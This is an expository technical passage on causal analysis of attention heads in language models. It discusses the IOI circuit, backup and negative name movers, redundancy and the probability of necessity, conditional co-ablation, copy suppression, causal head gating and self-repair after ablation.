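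The IOI circuit follows a simple rule: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that leaves "Mary". A head "attends to" a word when it puts much of its weight there, and the heads work in this order:

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", two *previous-token heads* attend to "John" and copy information about it forward.
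2. At the second "John", three *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John", and four *induction heads* attend to "went", where they find what the previous-token heads wrote. Both groups signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
3. At the final "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S is the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and use this signal to steer the next group away from "John".
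4. Also at "to", three *name-mover heads* attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The other ten of the 26 heads are eight *backup name movers* and two negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name.

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and held every other head at its original value. This isolates the head's direct effect on a chosen target, which can be the logits or the input to a later head.

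They then tested what the S-inhibition heads do by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the new outputs gave the wrong position for the repeated name, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When they gave the right position but the wrong name, it fell only to 1.77. When both were wrong, it fell to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers therefore rely more on where the repeated name appears than on which name it is.

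### Removing the name movers

Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found heads with a larger direct effect than before. They labelled eight of these as backups, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly track "John". Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

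Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57 on that template.

| Heads removed | Fall when removed one at a time, added up | Fall when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

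Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects suggest. Each group looks unimportant while the other is in place. The fall of 0.28 is 11% of the original logit difference, more than Wang and colleagues' 5%, but the two studies used different sentences and replacement values.

However, about half of the logit difference remains after all 11 heads are removed, and the model still gets 71% of prompts right. If "right" means preferring "Mary" to "John", and the intact model gets nearly every prompt right, as it did for Wang and colleagues, then PN for the whole group is a little under 0.3.

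The backups also provide only part of the compensation. Gong and colleagues added up the direct contributions of each group to the logit difference:

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

After the knockout, the backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, although Gong and colleagues credit the backups with keeping the fall small. Some of the other heads' increase comes from the negative name movers, which then push less against the right name.

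### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied redundant causes long before researchers began ablating attention heads. In Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, so her rock shatters the bottle and Billy's arrives too late. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet her throw was clearly a cause. This is preemption, in which one process produces the effect and a second would have produced it if the first had not. Hall distinguishes late preemption, as with the rocks, from early preemption, in which the actual cause also cuts off the backup process before it can finish.

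In overdetermination, both processes reach the effect and neither preempts the other. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, adapts Hall's example so that the two rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so a test that removes one throw at a time would find no cause.

Mueller argues that the same thing can happen in a network. Suppose two neurons can each raise a third neuron's activation almost to its ceiling. When both are active, removing either one has only a small effect, because the other keeps the activation near the ceiling. A researcher who tests neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

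Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. That fits a head that writes more strongly once the name movers are removed, but it cannot be true of all eight backup heads. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and two of the backup heads are also in layer 9. A head's input doesn't depend on heads in its own layer or later ones, so these two write the same output with or without the name movers. If their effect on the answer grows, the change must happen later in the network.

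Mueller also expects simple ablation to find the preempting cause and miss only the backup. By Gong and colleagues' figures, it would barely find either, because the separate effects of the three name movers add up to only 0.30. Path patching found the name movers because it holds the other heads fixed, which prevents the backups from responding.

The philosopher David Lewis used a similar idea for a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin. But once the first bullet is in the air, the second assassin has held back, so the death depends on that bullet, which depends on the first assassin. Lewis counts the first assassin as a cause because of this chain of dependence.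 Path patching likewise tests a name mover's output with the backups held in the state they were in while the name mover was working. It can support the claim that a name mover helped produce the answer, but not that the answer would have been wrong without it.

Lewis thought overdetermination a poor test for theories of causation, because people have no clear judgement about whether each factor counts as a cause. Mueller raises a more practical doubt about networks, which is that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect. But this argument works only for a continuous outcome, because scoring answers as right or wrong can make additive contributions perfectly redundant.

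### An OR gate of two heads

Suppose the logit difference is −1 without heads A and B, and each head adds 2. The difference is then 1 with only one head and 3 with both, so the model answers correctly whenever at least one head is present, as in an OR gate.

As in the earlier two-head model, neither head is necessary on its own, so each has a PN of 0, but the pair has a PN of 1.

Monotonicity holds because restoring a head never turns a right answer into a wrong one, whatever the state of the other head. Exogeneity also holds if the researcher runs every prompt under all four settings. Tian and Pearl's formula for the probability of necessity (PN) then gives the true values, which are (1 − 1)/1 = 0 for each head and (1 − 0)/1 = 1 for the pair.

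PN for A depends on the state of B. Suppose that B is in place on a proportion *q* of runs, chosen independently of A. Head A makes the difference only on the runs without B, so:

PN for A = 1 − *q*

In the ordinary model, *q* is 1, so PN is 0. If a coin toss decides whether to keep B, PN is 0.5. When *q* is below 1, PS for A is 1 because restoring A corrects every wrong answer. PS is undefined when *q* is 1.

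Three different models show how little the single-head values reveal about a pair:

| How the model uses the heads | PN for A | PN for B | PN for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It needs both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither head matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single-head values are the same in the first and third rows, although the pair is decisive in one and irrelevant in the other. Adding the values does not give PN for the pair, since they sum to 2 in the second row and a probability cannot exceed 1. If monotonicity holds for every combination of heads, PN for the pair must be at least as high as the larger single-head value, because removing a second head cannot repair a wrong answer. But when both values are 0, this lower bound is also 0 and does not constrain PN for the pair. Under redundancy, single-head PN still correctly measures the necessity of one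 head, but it is a poor guide to the necessity of the pair.

Testing every pair of heads is feasible in GPT-2 small, since its 144 heads make only 10,296 pairs. But if any one of three heads is enough to produce the behavior, every pair will look unnecessary too, and finding the redundancy would mean testing groups of three, of which there are 487,344.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they checked their circuit. If a model contains two identical circuits joined by an OR, a researcher who finds only one of them can reproduce the model's performance perfectly and still miss half of the mechanism. Similarly, on IOI, a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away.

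They therefore added a test called completeness. For any set of heads in the circuit, knocking out that set should leave the circuit and the full model with similar logit differences. There are far too many sets to test them all, so they tried a selection. The circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole groups such as the name movers. But when they built sets one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

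### Why dependence does not pass along a chain

An answer can depend on one head, and that head on an earlier one, without the answer depending on the earlier head. This is also easy to get wrong when reading a circuit diagram. Mueller explains why with another example from Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it.

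Backup heads can create the same pattern. Removing the name movers makes some backups write more strongly, and some of the model's correct answers then depend on those backups. But these answers do not depend on the removal, since the intact model also gets them right.

Each link in a circuit diagram therefore supports only a claim about the two components it joins. According to Mueller, dependence carries through from A to C by way of B if every path from A to C passes through B and A can set B to any of its possible values. A single neuron or attention head will rarely meet these conditions as B in a transformer, because information can take many routes. The whole residual stream after a layer is a better candidate for B, but it is much harder to interpret.

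Keeping only components that affect the final answer can exclude components that have little measurable effect on it but help to build something the model uses. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small open model. The circuit included a feature (a pattern of activation with a recognisable meaning) in layer 3 that promoted the next item in a sequence, but it did not show what produced that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome, instead of the model's answer, and found earlier features for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

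### Conditional co-ablation

To find redundant heads without trying every combination, Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads already known to do the job, which they call the primary set. They look for other heads whose removal matters more once the primary set is gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, gives each candidate head *u* a score relative to the primary set *S*:

score(*u*) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z_0 − z_u)

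Here z_0 is the intact model's list of logits, and the other subscripts identify the removed heads. The first term is the size of *u*'s effect with the primary set removed, and the second is its size in the intact model. A backup should score well above zero, while a head whose effect is the same size in both conditions scores zero, however large the effect.

E measures how unevenly the removal changes the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. E is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, which is correct because the probabilities stay the same. The researcher does not need to specify a right answer. Scoring the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run.

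Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their proof uses a small model with these logits:

z = base + [*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*] × *w*

The variable *s* is 1 when the primary set is in place and 0 when it is removed. The backup's activation *b* is 1 when the backup is in place and 0 when it is removed. The term *w* is a fixed push towards certain tokens. The bracket is an OR gate written as arithmetic. A third head also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

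With the primary set in place, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *b*, so removing the backup or slightly adjusting its activation changes nothing. The same is true of the irrelevant head. The two heads have the same activation, gradient (the effect of a tiny change in activation) and ablation effect, so any score based on these must rank them equally. Once the primary set is gone, the bracket equals *b*. Removing the backup now loses *w*, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

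A second proof shows that the change in a head's effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set, including those that involve several members at once. With three name movers, each candidate has seven interactions in all, and the method measures only their total.

#### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with the three name movers as the primary set and the eight documented backups as the heads to find. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing.

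| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method using only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. When Gong and colleagues applied the same before-and-after comparison to the best intact-model method, which uses gradients, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

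They also checked that the result depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random groups of three, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. Using these groups as the primary set in place of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, worse than guessing.

Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight top-ranked heads are documented backups. The benchmark also favours this kind of method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads gained influence. To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second set of five likely backups from attention patterns and other measurements of the intact model. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on that set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

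The proof about the intact model covers only a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect, and real backups can be found in other ways. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93 without removing any heads. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gives 0.96, though this requires knowing what a name mover does.

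#### Testing what the selected heads do

A ranking cannot show that the chosen heads compensate, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, which kept them from responding to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the documented backups were frozen and 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen.

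They then added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups and measured its incompleteness, the gap between how much the logit difference falls in the full model and in the circuit when the name movers are removed. The gap dropped from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads resulted in a gap of 0.50. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

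Gong and colleagues rely on a further test to identify the backups. They removed the name movers together with the selected heads, and compared the result with that of removing the name movers and the documented backups. They describe the match as close, but the logit differences were 0.99 apart on average. With eight random heads in place of the selected ones, the gap was only somewhat larger, at 1.24. The match was better for the full set of output probabilities.

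#### Eight other models

No documented list of backups exists for other models, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each model had to continue a random sequence of tokens that had already appeared once. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, and each method was used to choose ten more heads to remove with them.

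In all eight models, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. Averaged across model families, the factor was 6.7. However, the gradient method that had reached only 0.665 on IOI averaged 6.9 here without removing the primary set first, so conditional co-ablation's large advantage on IOI did not carry over. Any head that matters to the task also scores well on this test, whether or not it was dormant beforehand, so the test gives little evidence that these models contain backups like those in GPT-2 small.

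#### The need for a known primary set

Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to supply a primary set, and Gong and colleagues treat finding one as a separate problem. The set does not have to be complete. With just one of the three name movers, the AUC was still 0.94. Including the wrong heads does more harm. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

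Wang and colleagues had already found the IOI name movers through their direct effect on the output. In the OR gate, a researcher who only removes one head at a time and counts wrong answers would get a PN of 0 for both heads, and so would have no reason to put either in the primary set.

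## Attention heads that lower the correct answer

In the OR gate, restoring a head never made a right answer wrong, so monotonicity held. Two heads in the IOI circuit, the negative name movers, seem to violate monotonicity. They lower the score of the correct name, and the model's output favors "Mary" more strongly without them. But whether such heads violate monotonicity depends on how they affect the answer on other prompts and on which outcome the researcher measures.

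### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The two negative name movers are L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10. Wang and colleagues found that both attend to names much as the name movers do, but lower the score of any name they attend to. When they simulated each head attending fully to one name, in 98% of cases that name was among the five tokens the head lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

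McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a more general mechanism:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On IOI, the same steps lower the score of the correct answer. The name movers predict "Mary", then L10H7 attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers that name's score, even though repeating it is correct here.

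McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to check the last two steps. They calculated how L10H7 would change every token's score if it attended to a given token. For 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was itself among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated which earlier token the head would attend to most when the model was predicting a given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. On real text, when the head gave a token substantial attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

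They then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. The reduced head could only lower tokens it attended to, and only those the model was already predicting most strongly. It reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the output probabilities. It also reproduced 82% of the head's average effect on loss (the training penalty, which falls as the next word's probability rises), but only 45% of the absolute change in loss on individual completions. Copy suppression therefore explains L10H7's average usefulness better than its effect on individual completions.

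### Help and harm on ordinary text

L10H7 lowers the model's loss on average. It also makes the model less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more so.

Yet McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 does harm on almost as many completions as it helps on. Half of its average benefit comes from large successes on just 5% of completions. Most other heads in the last three layers also do harm on more than a quarter of completions, and L8H10 and L9H5 do harm on more than half, although both help on average.

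If the outcome is the probability of the correct next word, monotonicity requires that a head never lowers it. Most late heads in GPT-2 small violate this requirement, though even a tiny decrease counts as a violation. The figures also describe each head's direct contribution, and later layers might offset some of the decrease.

### What an average can establish

If a head hurt on some prompts and helped on none, its effect would still be monotone, but in the opposite direction. The researcher could treat the head's *removal* as the cause. Removal would never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so Tian and Pearl's formulas would apply. Monotonicity fails in both directions only if the head helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

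If the model answers a share *r* of prompts correctly only with the head (rescued) and a share *s* correctly only without it (spoiled), removing the head changes accuracy by *s* − *r*.

| Accuracy after removing the head | What follows |
|---|---|
| Rises by 2 points | The head spoils at least 2% of prompts, and may rescue others |
| Stays the same | The head rescues as many prompts as it spoils, possibly none |
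| Falls by 2 points | The head rescues at least 2% of prompts, and may spoil others |

An average gain from ablation therefore proves that the head hurt performance on some of the prompts tested. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports such gains for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In a version with 144 heads, removing a single head sometimes improved image retrieval, raising mean recall by up to 1.2%. Removing all the individually harmful heads together improved it further.

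An average loss does not show that a head is harmless. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studies the same problem for changes to online platforms and for social programmes such as job training, and calls *s* the "fraction negatively affected". If the four combinations of outcomes with and without treatment are equally common, the treatment has no average effect but harms a quarter of the people who receive it.

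Kallus proves that ordinary data identify this fraction only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome under at least one of the two treatments never varies. This condition rarely holds for people, but it always holds for a frozen network that picks its highest-scoring token, because the prompt fixes its answer under both treatments.

Even when a paper publishes only averages, breaking them down by type of prompt can reveal harm. In the earlier example, the model got 85 of 100 prompts right with the head and 70 without it, which could happen even if the head did no harm. But if 20 of those prompts are of one type, and the model gets 7 of them right with the head and 15 without it, the head must spoil at least 8 prompts, even though removing it lowers overall accuracy.

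### Heads that change answers in both directions

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested L10H7 and L11H10 on two types of prompt. The first type states a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then asks the model to complete the same sentence. GPT-2 usually repeats the falsehood. Campregher and colleagues multiplied the weight that the two heads put on the stated answer and counted how often the model gave the true one instead:

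| Weight multiplied by | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

The second type of prompt states the truth, so the model only has to copy it. On these prompts, the share of correct answers fell steadily as the weight increased, to below 90% at five times the normal weight and below 70% at ten times.

Copy suppression predicts both results, because the heads suppress the stated answer whether or not it is true. Amplifying random heads in the same layers by up to ten times did not stop the model from mostly repeating the falsehoods, so the effect is specific to these two heads.

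Strengthening the two heads therefore corrects some answers and spoils others, which violates monotonicity in both directions. But it does so by raising attention to levels the model never produces by itself. Setting the weight to zero is closer to an ablation, and it made at least 347 right answers on the false statements wrong. The declines reported for the true statements come from amplification, so they don't establish how many answers the heads spoil at normal strength.

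*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) found that removing a group of six attention heads from a binary classifier had mixed effects. The model got 257 fewer positive cases right and 50 more negative cases right. These are net changes, so the heads had made at least 257 answers right and at least 50 wrong. The overall total would show only a loss of 207 correct answers. This result applies to the group, and each head alone could still be monotone in one direction or the other.

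Both studies suggest a common way for monotonicity to fail. A head that always pushes towards one answer helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. A researcher can sometimes avoid the problem by defining the outcome as whether the model answers "positive", instead of whether it answers correctly. Without the six heads, the model called fewer cases positive in both classes, as it would if the heads only ever pushed towards "positive". Monotonicity might hold for that outcome, and PN would then measure how often the heads were necessary for a "positive" answer, right or wrong.

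Some heads favour the correct answer on some prompts and the wrong one on others. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 favours the false statement when the answer is a location and the true answer when it is a language. Its average contribution to the logit difference between the two answers was only 0.03, but the standard deviation across prompts was 0.78. L18H10, another head with opposite effects in different categories, averaged 0.00. A search that ranks heads by their average contribution would discard both.

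### How the outcome affects the verdict

On IOI, the negative name movers lower the logit difference, but McDougall and colleagues note that they do not lower it enough to change the model's top prediction. If the outcome is whether the model prefers "Mary" to "John", a head can cause a wrong answer on at most 0.7% of IOI sentences, because GPT-2 small with all its heads in place prefers the wrong name on only that share.

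When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions "Mary" a second time, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. A head could therefore cause a wrong answer on up to 23.4% of these prompts, a higher limit than before, though nobody has reported how often the negative name movers actually do.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 99.5% of answers right on a task that repeats a sequence of four words, and 0% right on simple addition. Only one of the 200 answers on the first task was wrong, so a head could have caused at most one error. On addition, no answer was right with all the heads in place, so no head could have been responsible for a correct one. Accuracy would therefore make almost every head look monotone, whatever it did inside the model.

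Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer instead. On the repetition task, removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, which divides the probability by about 1.5. For random groups of five heads, the average effect ranged from a rise of 0.03 to a fall of 0.11 (the 5th to 95th percentiles), so removing some heads must raise the log-probability. Huang reports each head's average effect, but not the number of prompts on which removing it helps or hurts.

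### Causal head gating

Removing one head at a time measures each head's effect with every other head in place. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. They freeze the model's weights and fit the gates to make the target text as probable as possible.

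If a head makes no difference to the task, its gate could settle anywhere. To deal with this, Nam and colleagues add a second term that nudges every gate up or down:

loss = −Σ log P(target text) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(gate)

The function σ⁻¹ increases with the gate, so a positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. They first fit the gates with λ at zero, then run two further fits from that common starting point, one with each sign. Comparing the two gives three classes:

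| Class | Gate when pushed up | Gate when pushed down | Expected effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | No change |

They applied the method to four of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about mathematics, syntax and common sense. They repeated each fit with ten random seeds. As a check, they switched heads on and off in the gated model. The probability of the target text changed as expected from the heads' classes. For example, it rose when they removed interfering heads.

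Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering with at least one seed, but far fewer kept the same class with all ten. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Task | Facilitating: every seed | Facilitating: at least one | Interfering: every seed | Interfering: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
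| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads with little overlap, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. This redundancy can explain why a head is facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in another, as in the OR gate. A head can switch between facilitating and interfering only if its effect changes sign depending on the state of other heads. The section "Interaction effects in activation patching" covers such effects.

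Some of the variation may come from the fitting, since the network's weights are the same for every seed. Two fits may find different sets of heads that both work, or one may stop at a worse solution.

Using more seeds also inflates the "at least one" figures. On syntax, 25.6% of heads were facilitating. If each fit assigned that label at random, about 95% of heads would receive it at least once in ten fits (1 − 0.744¹⁰), and practically none would receive it every time. In fact, 68–73% received it at least once and 0.7–1.5% received it every time, so the fits agree on facilitating heads more than chance would predict.

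The evidence is weaker for interfering heads. If every head had an 8% chance of being labelled interfering in each fit, 57% would receive the label at least once and almost none would receive it every time. The syntax results look much like this. They give little reason to think that particular heads are harmful regardless of what the other heads do, though they don't show that the labels are random.

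The method also provides little evidence about monotonicity across prompts, because it fits one set of gates to a whole dataset. A head that helped on 60% of questions and hurt on 40% could still get a gate of 1. An interfering label is more informative, because if closing a gate raises the average log-probability of the target texts, the head must have lowered the log-probability of at least some of them, given the other gates in that fit.

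### Effects where there is nothing to decide

A head can also have a measurable effect without contributing to the task. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads, as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model writes each code one character at a time. Saha Roy removed heads at these steps and measured how far the model's preference for the character it produced fell.

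As a control, Saha Roy applied the same procedure to ordinary prose in the model's reasoning, with a random letter as the "chosen" character. There was nothing to decide at these points, yet 309 heads tested positive and 282 tested negative, together 37% of all heads. The test was designed to keep false discoveries to about 5%, so most of these effects are probably real. Removing a head changes many scores at once, including the random letter's.

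Counting only the signs of these effects would make hundreds of heads appear helpful and hundreds appear harmful, even though there was no decision at the control points for them to influence. Saha Roy therefore subtracts each head's average effect at the control points from its effect at real decisions. When Saha Roy compared one half of the control points with the other half in the same way, no heads stood out.

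After this correction, some heads still lowered the model's preference for the code it chose. Removing the eight lowest-ranked heads together strengthened the preference for that code's first letter by 36% at the median. But this measures the effect on the chosen code, not the correct one. The model's codes matched the reference codes poorly (an F1 score of 0.168, where 1 is perfect), so a head that lowers the preference for the chosen code may be raising it for the correct one.

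### The counts a test would report

A direct test of monotonicity would use one head and one method of removing it, run every prompt with and without the head, and report how many prompts the model answers correctly in each of four groups: both times, only with the head, only without it, and neither time. If each of the two middle groups contains at least one prompt, monotonicity fails in both directions on that set. A count of zero is weaker evidence, because a head that causes a wrong answer on none of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts could still do so on up to about 0.3% of prompts from the same source, at 95% confidence.

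For a continuous outcome, the researcher would count the prompts on which removing the head raises or lowers the score by more than a stated amount, and report the same counts for control points like Saha Roy's. Researchers who choose a head because it looks harmful should count its effects on new prompts, since the most extreme of many heads will rank that high partly by chance.

The code also has to remove the output of the intended head. Huang found an existing program that set part of an attention layer's output to zero after the layer had mixed its heads. Its results barely correlated with those of a correct ablation (0.06), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. Counts from such a program would not describe any single head.

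None of the results above includes all four counts for a single head. McDougall and colleagues come closest. They report the share of completions on which each late head does harm, but they measure direct contributions to the loss instead of changed answers. Saha Roy counts the summaries on which removing the eight top-ranked heads does more damage than removing random ones (95 of 100 for a code's first letter), but we can't tell from that count how often any one head hurts. Campregher and colleagues ran the same 10,000 prompts with the two suppression heads' attention to the stated answer at normal strength and at zero. Comparing those answers prompt by prompt would give the four counts for the pair without new experiments.

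## Self-repair after ablation, from small models to large ones

The number of answers that change when a researcher removes an attention head also depends on how the rest of the network responds. In GPT-2 small, other heads made up for most of what the removed name movers had contributed. Researchers call this compensation self-repair and have found it in many models, on ordinary text as well as on IOI. It can make a component's total effect much smaller than its direct contribution.

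### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two quantities in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they took the token to which the model gave the highest probability and measured each layer's effect on that token's logit in two ways.

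They measured the direct contribution by applying the model's final conversion into logits to the layer's output alone. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output at the last position with its value from another prompt, reran the later layers and recorded the change in the logit. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged the results of 15.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output. To find out why it was smaller, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct contribution of every later layer.

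In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Late MLP layers also responded to the ablation. In the intact model, many of them lower the score of the most likely token, much as copy-suppression heads do. McGrath and colleagues call this "erasure". When the ablated attention layer no longer promoted that token, these MLP layers erased it less.

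For each ablation, they then added up the changes in all later layers and compared the sum with the direct contribution lost from the ablated layer. These changes restored about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where the response was strongest. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 1 logit would have a total effect of only about 0.3 logits. At layer 23, a linear fit between the loss and the response explained 92% of the variation between prompts, and almost all of the response came from the erasing MLP layers. Early layers contributed almost nothing directly but had large total effects, because later layers build on their output.

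DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair. It may still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small, as Wang and colleagues suggested. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss, but they did not test this.

They also use a small model to show why a total effect of zero is hard to interpret. A component outputs x, which normally equals the input u. The rest of the network adds a response f, so the final output is y = x + f.

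| | Response f | Output when x = u | Output when x is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Always −x | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | u | u |

Removing the component does not change the output in either row, so the component is not necessary in either case. But under erasure its contribution never reaches the output, while under self-repair it supplies the intact model's entire output.

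### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large part of a network to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, over a million tokens of the text used to train it. They replaced the head's output with its value on unrelated text, recorded the logit of the correct next token, and calculated:

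self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablation reduces that contribution to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.7, the same calculation gives −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda treat as damage to later components instead of repair.

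Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating many late attention heads in Pythia-1B and in other models, including GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens the network restored almost nothing, and on others it restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct token scored higher without the head. They doubt that a single mechanism or simple rule explains self-repair.

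The cases of overcorrection are relevant to the monotonicity assumption. A head can contribute directly to the right token's score and still lower its final score, because other components would more than make up for the head's absence. A positive direct contribution therefore does not rule out a negative overall effect.

#### Normalisation

Some self-repair occurs even when no other component changes its output. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size, in a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S' the divisor after it, then for a head with no later components to respond:

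change in the logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in the head's direct contribution

If the original logit is 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S' is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor therefore makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

How often this happens depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

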